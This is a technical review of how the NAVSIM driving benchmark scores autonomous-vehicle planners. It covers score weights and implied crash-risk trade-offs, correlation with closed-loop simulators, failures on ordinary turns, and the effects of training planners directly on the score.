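*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, defines an at-fault collision as one in which the car hits something stationary, hits anything with its front, or hits something with its side while in a junction or across several lanes. There is no penalty if a replayed vehicle runs into the back of the car. This is reasonable, since replayed traffic can't brake, but it also means the collision gate doesn't discourage sudden braking in front of a lorry.

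To compute the TTC term, the program moves the car ahead from each moment of the plan at constant speed and heading for up to 0.9 s, and sets the term to 0 if this leads to a collision. Suppose a stationary vehicle is 49.5 m ahead and the plan holds a steady 10 m/s. After four seconds the gap is 9.5 m, which takes 0.95 s to close, so the plan passes both the collision and TTC checks. To stop in the remaining distance, the car would have to brake at 10²/(2 × 9.5) = 5.3 m/s², which is above the comfort limit.

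The program measures progress differently from nuPlan. It uses PDM-Closed to estimate how far the car could get in the scene without crashing or leaving the road, and divides the planner's progress by that distance. The result can't exceed 1, and a low value doesn't count if the estimated distance is under 5 m.

Human drivers cover only 87.5% of this distance on NAVSIM's standard test set. They pass nearly every other check, so their score is (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.875 + 2 × 0.999)/12 = 0.948, or 94.8 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. They lose almost all of the other 5.2 points for not driving as far as PDM-Closed, a rule-based program, calculates is possible. PDM-Closed itself did worse on collisions than the learned planners in a comparison in *iPad* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Its collision score was 94.6, even though it received exact object positions, while the learned planners scored between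 97.2 and 98.6.

NAVSIM fixes the problem that let a planner without cameras win on nuScenes. It excludes scenes in which holding speed and heading scores above 80. On the remaining scenes, a small network given only the car's motion and the driving command scores 65.6, while the four sensor-based planners in the original comparison score 83 to 84.

### The second version

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS. *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists its gates and weights:

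$$\text{EPDMS}=\text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The new gates are driving direction (DDC), which works as in nuPlan, and traffic lights (TLC). Autoware's *EPDMS Metrics*, which adapts the score for an open-source driving platform, gives thresholds for the other new terms. Lane keeping (LK) fails if the car is more than 0.5 m from the centre of its lane for two continuous seconds, except in places such as junctions. History comfort (HC) applies the old comfort limits to the plan together with the previous 1.5 s of driving, which catches plans that are smooth in themselves but begin with a jolt.

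Extended comfort (EC) compares two consecutive plans over the period they share. The plans fail if the root-mean-square difference between their accelerations exceeds 0.7 m/s², or if their jerk or turning differs too much. A planner therefore loses points when its consecutive plans differ too much, even if each plan is smooth.

EPDMS also automatically passes the planner on any check that the recorded human trajectory fails in the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the purpose as reducing false penalties. The first version of the score had left out traffic lights to avoid such penalties, because errors in the recorded light states made human drivers appear to run red lights.

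The rule ignores how serious each fault was. If the human's car clipped the edge of the mapped road by a few centimetres, a planner that drives off the road in the same scene also passes. This should rarely matter on the standard test set. In its 2,406 scenes with a turn, *LaWanle* reports that human drivers never failed the drivable-area check and failed the direction check in 0.4% of cases. They failed extended comfort in 30%, but according to Autoware's description, the rule does not apply to that term.

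The full test has two stages. The first scores a plan from the real recording. The second scores further plans from synthetic views, generated in advance, of positions the car might have reached. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) gives the combination:

$$\text{EPDMS}_{\text{two-stage}}=s_1\sum_j w_j\,s_{2,j}$$

Here s₁ is the first plan's score, and s₂,ⱼ is the score from follow-up view j. The weights wⱼ sum to 1 and are larger for views closer to where the first plan ended. A planner that scores 0.9 in the first stage and a weighted average of 0.8 in the second gets 0.72. Many papers report only the first stage, so their scores look much higher. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that some published scores predate a correction to the human-fault rule, which makes them hard to compare with newer ones.

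### What a crash costs in progress

A plan that passes the gates loses 2/12 of the PDMS if it fails comfort and 5/12 if it makes no progress. Braking or cornering too hard, even for a moment, therefore lowers the score as much as falling 40% short of the attainable progress, which is 12 m in a scene where the car could cover 30 m.

The formula has no weight for crashes, but it still sets a price for them. A plan with full marks scores 1 if it works and 0 if the car crashes, so with crash chance q its expected score is 1 − q. A plan that passes every check but makes no progress scores 7/12. The two are equal when

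$$1-q=\frac{7}{12}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{5}{12}\approx 42\%$$

This corresponds to the indifference point in the audit of reward functions, but for a single four-second plan.

The same calculation gives smaller, more realistic trade-offs. A plan that achieves only 90% of the attainable progress scores 11.5/12, so a bolder plan has a higher expected score if its chance of crashing is below 1 in 24 (about 4%). A plan that brakes above the comfort limit but is otherwise perfect scores 10/12, so a smooth plan has a higher expected score if its chance of crashing is below 1 in 6.

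These figures are an illustration, not a measurement of any planner. They assume that:

- the crash is an at-fault collision with a road user, so that the score is 0;
- the risky plan gets full marks whenever it doesn't crash, including for TTC;
- the attainable progress is more than 5 m;
- the planner maximises its average score and can't tell in advance which scenes will end in a crash.

The last assumption matters because the simulation is deterministic, so a given plan either always crashes or never crashes in a given recorded scene. The risk comes from information the planner lacks. In practice, a risky plan would also fail the TTC check in some scenes where it narrowly avoids a crash, which would lower the acceptable risk.

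Under the same assumptions, EPDMS is somewhat stricter. A plan that makes no progress scores 11/16, so the break-even chance of a crash falls to 5/16, or 31%. In nuPlan, a plan that makes no progress scores 0 if the human driver kept going, so a plan that would get full marks unless it crashed has the higher expected score at any crash chance below 100%.

Dauner and colleagues took their weights from PDM-Closed and the 2023 nuPlan challenge. They found that the top three entries in the first NAVSIM challenge kept their places when all three weights were equal, so the ranking of those planners was robust. This doesn't show that the weights reflect an acceptable attitude to risk. Even with equal weights, the break-even crash chance would be one in three.

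### Does the score predict closed-loop driving?

Dauner and colleagues tested PDMS on 151 planners (37 rule-based and 114 learned) in 396 nuPlan scenes. PDMS correlated better with nuPlan's closed-loop score than nuPlan's displacement-based score did, and this held for each of the five planner types. But the closed-loop score uses nearly the same terms as PDMS, so some of the correlation comes from that overlap.

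Wang and colleagues, who had found no significant correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving in seven planners, tried a more independent comparison. They collected published results for eight planners that had a PDMS as well as a driving score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive's driving score is

$$\text{DS}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{RC}_i\prod_j p_{ij}$$

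where RC is the percentage of route i that the car completed and each p is a penalty factor for one infraction. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

| Planner | PDMS | Collision avoidance (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
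| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

PDMS correlated with the driving score far better than displacement error did (Spearman correlation 0.90, p = 0.002). Among its components, progress had the highest correlation at 0.83, followed by staying on the road at 0.71, time to collision at 0.59 and collision avoidance at 0.45. Comfort was at least 99.9 for every planner, so it couldn't help rank them.

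SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It ranked third by PDMS but only fifth by driving score, and Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to its caution. A car that keeps well away from other road users can miss gaps in traffic, and CARLA multiplies the score by 0.7 when a car drives too slowly or runs out of time.

This explanation is plausible, but it fits their data poorly. Wang and colleagues say they used the Bench2Drive protocol. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that this protocol leaves speed out of the driving score and reports it separately. Hydra-NeXt, for example, scores 73.9 without the slow-driving penalty and 65.9 with it. SafeDrive could still have lost points on routes it didn't finish, but on NAVSIM it made more progress than Hydra-NeXt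 and VADv2, the two planners that overtook it in driving score. Some of the drop may also be noise, because the same model's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

Eight planners are too few to rank the components confidently. The rough 95% intervals are about −0.4 to 0.9 for the correlation with collision avoidance and 0.3 to almost 1 for the correlation with progress. Removing just SafeDrive raises the correlation with collision avoidance from 0.45 to 0.67. The collision scores also all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, so they have little variation to correlate with other scores.

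The driving score also isn't a measure of safety, and testing more planners wouldn't change that. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone. Because the score is proportional to the share of the route completed, planners that make more progress have an advantage, which would be larger if slow-driving penalties were included. Wang and colleagues also found that adding the scores for progress and staying on the road, without any collision term, gives the same correlation of 0.90. PDMS therefore seems useful for predicting a planner's rank on Bench2Drive, but it is weak evidence about which planner would hurt fewer people.

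### When comfort goes with worse driving

Guo and colleagues took 20 checkpoints (copies of the network saved during training) of one planner, iPad, and compared their scores on recorded data with their driving on Bench2Drive. iPad proposes 64 trajectories and drives the one with the highest predicted score. It learns to predict the scores given by a formula like PDMS.

The total score and progress correlated positively with the driving score, but comfort, collision avoidance and time to collision (TTC) correlated negatively. Guo and colleagues suspect that the results for collision avoidance and TTC arose because those measures were scored in replayed traffic, which doesn't react to the car, whereas Bench2Drive's traffic does. On comfort, they point out that Bench2Drive has many hazards that require abrupt braking.

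The definition of comfort probably contributed. On the Bench2Drive data, a plan fails the comfort test if its acceleration or rate of turn exceeds the highest value in the expert's recording. A car that reaches a hazard faster than the expert did may have to brake harder, which the comfort term then penalizes.

Checkpoints from one planner tend to be similar, so small random differences can produce a correlation. But the paper's comparison of different planners shows the same pattern. Bench2Drive measures comfort as the share of a drive that is smooth. All five planners with a comfort score above 40 had driving scores below 46. Of the seven with comfort below 30, five had driving scores of about 60 or more. The comparison includes two versions of the planner TCP. The version that outputs steering and pedal commands had a comfort score of 51.5 and a driving score of 30.5, while the version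 that outputs a trajectory had a comfort score of 18.1 and a driving score of 59.9.

Rough driving does not by itself lead to a higher driving score. AD-MLP, the network without cameras, had a comfort score of 22.6 and the lowest driving score of all, 18.1. Every Bench2Drive route contains a dangerous situation, so the relationship between comfort and driving score could be quite different in ordinary traffic.

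### Failing ordinary turns

LaWanle, released in November 2026, tests ordinary left and right turns of about 90° at junctions. It includes 269 turns from three simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which reconstruct real drives and render a new camera view wherever the car goes. A human drove every turn in the original recording.

A turn starts 20 m before the junction and ends 5 m beyond it. The car fails if it leaves the road, causes a collision, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction. Crossing a lane marking or running a red light doesn't count as a failure. The results exclude turns that end for unrelated reasons, such as another driver's mistake.

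| Planner | NAVSIM EPDMS | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The six planners passed 36% of the turns on average, and the best single result was 68%. On NAVSIM, the four planners that have an EPDMS scored within 6 points of the human drivers. Even in NAVSIM's turn scenes, 86 to 95% of these four planners' plans succeeded under a stricter rule that included red lights.

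Leaving the road was the most common cause of failed turns, while at-fault collisions with other vehicles ended only about a tenth of them. DrivoR, WA-JEPA and garage passed at most 41% of turns on Odyssey, but at least 87% of equally long stretches of straight road.

To find the cause, the researchers drove each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different starting positions. Most planners had mixed results on 23 to 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. The outcome was hard to predict from the car's approach. Ten metres before the junction, four in five runs had a heading within 2° of the successful ones, and two in five of those still failed. In the failing runs, the car's heading drifted away from the human path inside the junction, and the planner corrected it too little.

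Two experiments support this account. In the first, the researchers repeated turns that a planner had passed, but rotated the car by 4° as it entered the junction. When they rotated it in the direction each planner was sensitive to, garage failed 3 of 17 turns and WA-JEPA failed 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In the second, they repeated failed turns and rotated every plan by the car's current heading error, typically one or two degrees. This fixed 7 of garage's 10 failed turns and 20 of 42 on Odyssey. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction fixed none of garage's failed turns and one on Odyssey.

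NAVSIM misses this failure for the same reason as other open-loop tests, and the second stage helps little because its views stay close to the human's path. In about half of the turn scenes, the car is already turning, so the planner only has to continue the turn. In the others, four seconds is often too short for a missed turn to affect the score much. In one scene where the human turned right by 50°, a version of garage without route information planned to go almost straight on and scored 0.95, while the normal version planned the turn and scored 0.98.

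The results depend partly on the simulator, so the 36% does not estimate how often these planners would fail on a real road. The developers of five models had each used one of the three simulators for training or for reported results. Those models passed 64% of turns on the simulator their developers had used, but only 36% on the other two. The results also depend on the controller, the software that turns plans into steering. When the researchers replaced Odyssey's controller with one like AlpaSim's, a planner of their own passed half as many turns. They also tested whether rendering errors, late turn commands or inaccurate routes explained the failures, and none did.

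Closed-loop scores can also fail to reveal this weakness. garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46 on HUGSIM's own benchmark, but garage passes 51% of the turns and WA-JEPA passes 68%. The benchmark mostly tests reactions to vehicles its designers added, some of which are programmed to steer into the car.

The researchers also trained a planner to turn. They started from the lane-keeping model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and retrained 5% of its parameters. Training on human recordings raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. They then let it drive in AlpaSim and trained it on the situations it got into, each labelled with a path back to the human driver's line, which raised the rate to 76%. On Odyssey and HUGSIM, where it had no training, its final pass rates were 56% and 47%. Further training on examples of cars deliberately pushed off course, as in ChauffeurNet,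 taught it to recover from those pushes but didn't improve its turns on any simulator.

On NAVSIM's turn scenes, 84% of this planner's plans succeeded, the lowest share of the five planners tested, but it had the highest pass rate on AlpaSim and Odyssey.

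## Training on the score itself, 2024 to 2026

A program computes the NAVSIM score, so developers can run it on their training scenes and train a planner to raise the score directly. The planner then doesn't have to match one human path when several would be safe, and its developers don't have to invent their own reward function. Many of the highest-scoring planners of 2025 and 2026 are trained this way.

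So far, training on the score has usually raised it, mostly because planners learned to stay on the road. It has done much less to prevent collisions. In a simulator test of five planners, the training greatly lowered the scores of three instead of raising them when a different program carried out their plans.

### Prediction, reward and search

A network can learn to predict the score of any plan. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hydra-MDP++*, grouped 700,000 recorded four-second trajectories into a fixed set of representative ones, 8,192 in their examples. Before training, they simulated each of these in every training scene and stored the results of checks such as collisions, road departures and progress. The network learns to predict the stored results from camera images, with the loss

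$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{kd}}=-\sum_{m,i}\Big[\hat S_i^m\log S_i^m+(1-\hat S_i^m)\log(1-S_i^m)\Big]$$

where Ŝ is the simulated result of trajectory i on check m and S is the network's prediction. If a trajectory ends in a crash (Ŝ = 0), a predicted 10% chance of passing the collision check adds 0.11 to the loss, and a predicted 90% chance adds 2.3. Researchers call this distillation, because the network absorbs what the rule-based program computes. A second loss trains the network to recognise which trajectories are close to the human driver's.

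The simulation requires the positions of all road users over the next four seconds, so it can't run in a moving car. The network's predictions replace it, and the car drives the trajectory with the best combined prediction. The largest version of Hydra-MDP++ reached a PDMS of 91.0, compared with 89.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

The score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. ReCogDrive and NoRD, two planners that start from imitation, use PDMS itself. DiffusionDriveV2 likewise adds reinforcement learning to a planner that had learned by imitation. Zhu and colleagues give the full reward for Plan-R1, which trains on a variant of nuPlan's score:

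$$R=G_{\text{road}}\,G_{\text{road users}}\,G_{\text{obstacles}}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{comfort}+2\,\text{speed limit}+\text{progress}}{10}$$

The three gates penalise road departures and collisions. The program samples four plans per scene and compares each plan's reward with the average of the four. Another penalty discourages the planner from moving far from its imitation-trained version. According to Yang and colleagues, most reinforcement learning for driving models now uses this kind of group comparison, which comes from language models.

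Some developers adjust the score before using it as a reward. Qwen-Drive raises the weight on progress from 5 to 6, lowers the weight on time-to-collision from 5 to 4, and leaves comfort at 2. It also adds a reward for staying near the human driver's path.

TOAD, the method in *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), leaves the network unchanged and searches for a better plan in each scene. It starts from 64 plans proposed by another planner, DrivoR, and 64 random variations. The program then draws 64 new plans, keeps the best eight, draws the next 64 from around those, and repeats this for ten rounds. As Zhu and colleagues describe the version for NAVSIM's first score, it looks for the plan τ with the highest value of

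$$\widehat{\text{PDMS}}(\tau)-0.05\,P_{\text{comfort}}(\tau)-\lambda\,P_{\text{anchor}}(\tau)$$

The first term is the score that DrivoR's network predicts. The penalties discourage rough plans and plans that stray from an anchor. The car follows the resulting plan only if its predicted score is higher than that of the best starting plan.

### Adding the terms one at a time

ZTRS is a planner that learns from rewards without copying a human path in any scene, which makes it useful for testing what each group of terms does. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, gave it 16,384 fixed trajectories and computed a reward for all of them in every training scene. The network assigns each trajectory a a probability π in situation s, and training raises

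$$\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,\Psi(s,a), \qquad \Psi=\text{EPDMS}-0.2\,[\text{inconsistent with the previous plan}]$$

where the bracket is 1 if the plan fails the extended-comfort check and 0 otherwise. Since the program scores every trajectory, the network doesn't have to find good ones by chance. A standard method that samples trajectories scored 75.0 and 72.6 in two runs, while this one scored 85.3 and 85.5. Human driving still has some influence, because the fixed trajectories come from recordings.

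The researchers then trained ZTRS with only some of the reward terms. The safety terms cover collisions, road departures, driving direction, traffic lights, time-to-collision and lane keeping.

| Terms in the reward | Collision avoidance | Progress | Time-to-collision | History comfort | Extended comfort | EPDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 98.6 | 63.3 | 96.3 | 79.8 | 24.5 | 72.0 |
| Safety and progress | 98.4 | 83.8 | 97.8 | 96.0 | 49.8 | 82.4 |
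| Safety, progress and comfort | 97.8 | 84.1 | 97.0 | 98.2 | 77.2 | 85.3 |

When the reward had only safety terms, the planner had few collisions but made little progress. Adding a progress term also made its driving smoother, although the reward still had no comfort term. Many plans in a typical scene are equally safe, so the safety-only planner probably chose among them almost arbitrarily, and the progress term narrowed the choice.

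Collision avoidance got worse with each addition, falling from 98.6 to 97.8 out of 100 overall. That drop is equivalent to about 100 more collisions in the 12,000 test scenes, though some of it may be chance variation between training runs. EPDMS rose by 13 points over the same additions, so a developer who looked only at that total would have missed the decline.

When the same network learned to choose the human driver's path instead, it scored 98.5 for collision avoidance and 86.2 overall, both higher than with the full reward. Training on rewards worked better on navhard, a set of difficult NAVSIM scenes, where ZTRS scored 45.5 and GTRS-Dense, a similar planner that also learns from human drivers, scored 41.7.

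### Choosing plans with other weights

A planner that predicts each part of the score separately can combine the predictions with any weights. Li, Li and colleagues tried many sets of weights for Hydra-MDP++, because the network predicts some parts better than others. The best set raised a smaller version's PDMS from 85.0 to 86.5 and its score for staying on the road from 92.0 to 96.0.

DrivoR, which Kirby, Boulch and colleagues (2026) describe in *Driving on Registers*, proposes 64 trajectories and predicts six results for each. On NAVSIM's first version it combines them with the benchmark's own weights. The supplement to *Driving on Registers* gives different weights for the second version:

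| | Collision | Road | Direction | Time-to-collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 for each comfort term |
| DrivoR's choice of plan | 10 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 2 |

The weights on collision, road and direction are exponents. They don't change a simulated result of 0 or 1, but the network's predictions usually lie in between. If the network predicts a 95% chance of avoiding a collision, an exponent of 1 multiplies the plan's score by 0.95, and an exponent of 10 multiplies it by 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

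This makes the planner far more cautious. Under PDMS, a bold plan has a higher expected score than one that makes no progress unless its crash chance exceeds 42%. With DrivoR's weights, the plan without progress scores (14 + 2)/31, so the two are equal when

$$(1-q)^{10}=\frac{16}{31}\quad\Rightarrow\quad q\approx 6\%$$

The planner would take about a 1 in 200 chance of crashing to gain the last 10% of attainable progress, compared with 1 in 24 under PDMS. These figures assume the network's predictions are accurate probabilities. Even 1 in 200 would be far too high a risk for four seconds of real driving.

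Kirby and colleagues tuned these weights on a set of seven scenes that overlaps with the test set. The benchmark's authors approved this use. The planner became safer and more comfortable but made less progress.

They also tested a training target faster than the human driver, compressing a longer stretch of the human's path into four seconds so that some of DrivoR's proposals would go further. PDMS rose from 90.0 to 90.6, but EPDMS on the seven scenes fell from 39.4 to 37.8. With longer training, PDMS also kept rising up to 25 passes through the data, while EPDMS fell. Seven scenes are too few to measure the size of these losses, but the benchmark's second version starts some scenes with the car out of position, where cautious driving helps it recover. The first version, on which both changes helped, doesn't test this.

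### Different plans, same score

In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues compared several planners before and after their developers had optimised them for a driving score. They describe the scoring of a plan u as four steps:

$$S(u)=G\big(h(m(T(u)))\big)$$

A controller carries out the plan (T). A program then measures the resulting motion (m), turns each measurement into a sub-score (h) and combines the sub-scores (G). If any step removes the difference between two plans, they get the same score, no matter how differently the car would drive under each.

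NAVSIM computes driving direction but gives it a weight of zero in the final score, PDMS. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans in 37 scenes. In each pair, one plan followed the route and the other kept the same speed but ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to the side, against the direction of traffic. All the plans passed the collision and road checks. The wrong-way plans travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, yet the average difference in PDMS was 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1. With direction as a gate, as in EPDMS, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.80 lower.

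The third step removes most differences in comfort from the score, because any motion within the limits passes. Only 0.14% of 291,504 NAVSIM results failed the comfort check. No plan can fail one of the check's six parts, the lateral acceleration limit of 4.89 m/s², because the motion model always reports a lateral acceleration of zero. A plan that corners harshly can still fail other parts, such as the limit on the rate of turn.

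In 274 of 450 difficult scenes, multiple plans among DiffusionDriveV2's 800 candidates tied for the highest PDMS. The average tie included about 147 plans. Peak lateral acceleration among the tied plans ranged from 0.98 to 6.29 m/s², which corresponds to speeds from 7 m/s to nearly 18 m/s in a bend of 50 m radius.

NAVSIM first runs each plan through a controller that follows it only approximately, which smooths out many of the plan's jolts before the simulated car's motion is scored. Reinforcement learning raised the PDMS of ReCogDrive's 2-billion-parameter version from 0.863 to 0.905. The average peak acceleration in its plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's average peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

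To test this, Zhu and colleagues smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's planned positions, which removed 70 to 74% of the jitter in heading and changed PDMS by less than 0.01. They also evened out the speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans. This nearly halved the largest planned change of speed, from 2.46 to 1.31 m/s², and changed PDMS by 0.0002.

A finer comfort score would only partly solve this. The researchers replaced the pass/fail check with three scores that rise as the motion gets gentler. DiffusionDriveV2 still stayed ahead of the smoother original DiffusionDrive under all three, because the scores measured the motion after the controller had smoothed it.

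### What reinforcement learning changed

The table compares three planners before and after reinforcement learning. Jitter is the sum of the changes in turning along a plan, and the tracking gap is the largest distance between the plan and the simulated car. An asterisk marks changes that the statistical tests don't support.

| Measure | ReCogDrive-2B | Qwen-Drive | NoRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDMS | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.738 → 0.846 |
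| Driving direction | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.987 → 0.985* | 0.946 → 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.813 → 0.827 |
| Heading jitter (rad) | 0.50 → 1.69 | 0.48 → 0.55 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| Tracking gap (m) | 0.58 → 0.89 | 0.61 → 0.56 | 0.74 → 0.75* |
| Two-stage EPDMS | 0.278 → 0.270* | 0.303 → 0.306* | 0.178 → 0.257 |

ReCogDrive improved on its training score and got worse on every other measure in the table, although the drop in two-stage EPDMS could be due to chance. Two-stage EPDMS includes a check of whether consecutive plans agree. The share of real scenes that passed this check fell from 76% to 33% for ReCogDrive and from 81% to 34% for Qwen-Drive. Both planners stayed on the road more often and made more progress, but their overall scores hardly changed.

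NoRD, which also trained on PDMS, is the counterexample because it improved on nearly every measure, including several that PDMS leaves out. This may be partly because it started from a much lower score and had more to gain.

NoRD's reported progress also rose by 0.091, even though its plans became slower and 0.66 m shorter on average. NAVSIM counts progress as zero whenever a plan fails a gate, so

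$$\text{reported progress}=P(\text{pass})\times\text{average progress of passing plans}$$

NoRD's pass rate rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress among passing plans stayed at about 0.85. A rise in the progress score can therefore come entirely from fewer crashes and road departures.

### A gain that reverses

Passengers won't feel jolts that the controller removes. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and say that a benchmark isn't flawed just because its controller makes a planner work well. But these tests score one plan at a time, so they don't measure how each plan affects the next in closed-loop driving.

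They tested this in the simulator of World Engine, a system for further training of driving models. The simulator renders new camera images as the car moves, and the planner makes a new plan every half second for four seconds. The test used 288 scenes in which World Engine's own planner had failed. Other traffic followed its recorded motion.

The researchers carried out every planner's plans in two ways. One used NAVSIM's controller and motion model. The other, playback, moved the car to exactly where the plan put it half a second later, at the planned speed. The scenes, scoring and each planner's first plan were the same in both. The table gives average PDMS before and after optimisation.

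| Planner | With the controller | Change | With playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| DrivoR with TOAD's search | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

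With the controller, reinforcement learning cut Qwen-Drive's road departures from 66 to 27 of the 288 scenes, but with playback it raised them from 26 to 111.

The speeds in Qwen-Drive's plans suggest how this happens. Let $\hat v_k(t)$ be the speed that plan k gives for t seconds after its start. Under playback, the change in the car's speed from one plan to the next is

$$v_{k+1}-v_k=\big[\hat v_{k-1}(1.0)-\hat v_{k-1}(0.5)\big]+\big[\hat v_k(0.5)-\hat v_{k-1}(1.0)\big]$$

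The first bracket is the change in speed that the old plan intended, and the second is the new plan's revision of the speed for the same moment. Suppose the old plan gives 6 m/s after half a second and 5 m/s after a full second. Half a second in, the car is travelling at 6 m/s, and the new plan raises the speed for the one-second mark from 5 m/s to 8 m/s. The car then speeds up by 2 m/s instead of slowing down by 1 m/s.

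In an earlier playback run, 83% of the plans from the version of Qwen-Drive trained with reinforcement learning had the car slow down between 0.5 and 1.0 seconds into the plan. But the next plan revised the speed upwards by an average of 2.2 m/s. All seven revisions were upwards in 196 scenes, compared with only one scene for the imitation-trained version. At one junction, the car sped up from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s (62 km/h) in four seconds and left the road. The imitation-trained version approached the same junction slowly and stayed on the road.

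With the controller, the average upward revision was only 0.6 m/s. When the researchers kept the first plan for the full four seconds, switching to playback changed the score of the version trained with reinforcement learning by 0.005. The loss therefore seems to depend on repeated planning. The experiment doesn't establish which part of the motion the controller must remove to prevent the loss.

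Playback is the less realistic of the two, because a real car can't always reach the position and speed its plan specifies. The losses therefore don't predict how these planners would perform on a road. But a real car's controller will also differ from NAVSIM's, and results also changed a lot with the controller in the turning tests in *LaWanle*, so a developer who changes the controller needs to test the planner again.

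Zhu and colleagues list other limits. Their scenes are short and were chosen because a planner had failed in them. No traffic reacts to the car in the main comparison, although the same three planners also did worse in an earlier playback test with traffic that reacted. The study uses one released version of each planner, so it can't be used to estimate how much the results would vary if the developers repeated the training.

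### When the gains carry over

According to Zhu and colleagues, World Engine's developers had already found that gains on recorded scenes don't always carry over to closed-loop driving. But several planners have improved in closed loop after being optimised on a score.

ZTRS trained only on recorded scenes. In closed-loop tests in HUGSIM, it scored 32.9 according to the paper's table (its text gives 28.9), against 28.2 for GTRS-Dense. Li, Chang and colleagues take this as evidence that ZTRS isn't just exploiting its reward. It is some evidence, but HUGSIM's score, like ZTRS's reward, combines collisions, road departures, time-to-collision and comfort, so it would miss many of the same faults. In the harder scenes, where other vehicles drive aggressively, UniAD did better than ZTRS, though UniAD's training data partly overlaps with the test.

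DrivoR scored 35.7 in HUGSIM, the highest of the models that Kirby and colleagues compared. They first corrected errors in the simulator's code, including one in the heading it passed to the controller, so their figures aren't comparable with those for ZTRS. DrivoR failed almost half of the ordinary turns when *LaWanle* tested it in the same simulator.

TOAD's search barely changed DrivoR's PDMS on NAVSIM's standard test set (0.948 before and 0.949 after), but it helped in World Engine under both ways of carrying out plans. A developer relying on the NAVSIM score would have discarded a useful method.

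The search results also show how much the choice of terms in the objective matters. With the objective based on PDMS, one round of search on difficult scenes raised the top-ranked candidate's PDMS by 0.008 but lowered its direction score from 0.94 to 0.91. TOAD's penalties limited this drop, and the plans it actually chose after ten rounds scored 0.93 for direction. With the EPDMS version of the objective, which includes direction, the direction score rose slightly.

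*CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different risk, that a planner learns to exploit errors in the network that predicts its score. It uses a network like DrivoR's and alternates between two kinds of training. It first fits the scoring part to the true scores of the current proposals, then trains the proposing part towards the plans that the scoring part ranks highest, with a penalty for changing too much at once. PDMS reached 94.5 with this alternation, close to the human drivers' 94.8, but fell below 10 when both parts were updated together.

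Their analysis gives a condition under which an imperfect scorer still helps. Let p be the share of good plans among the current proposals, and suppose the share among the scorer's picks is higher by ξ. If one round of training moves the proposals a fraction α of the way towards the picks, with an error of at most η, the new share p′ satisfies

$$p'\ge p+\alpha\xi-\eta$$

In the tests, 35% of all proposals had a perfect PDMS, compared with 70% of those the scorer predicted would get at least 0.95. Moving a tenth of the way towards these proposals would raise the share of perfect plans by about 3.4 percentage points, minus the error.

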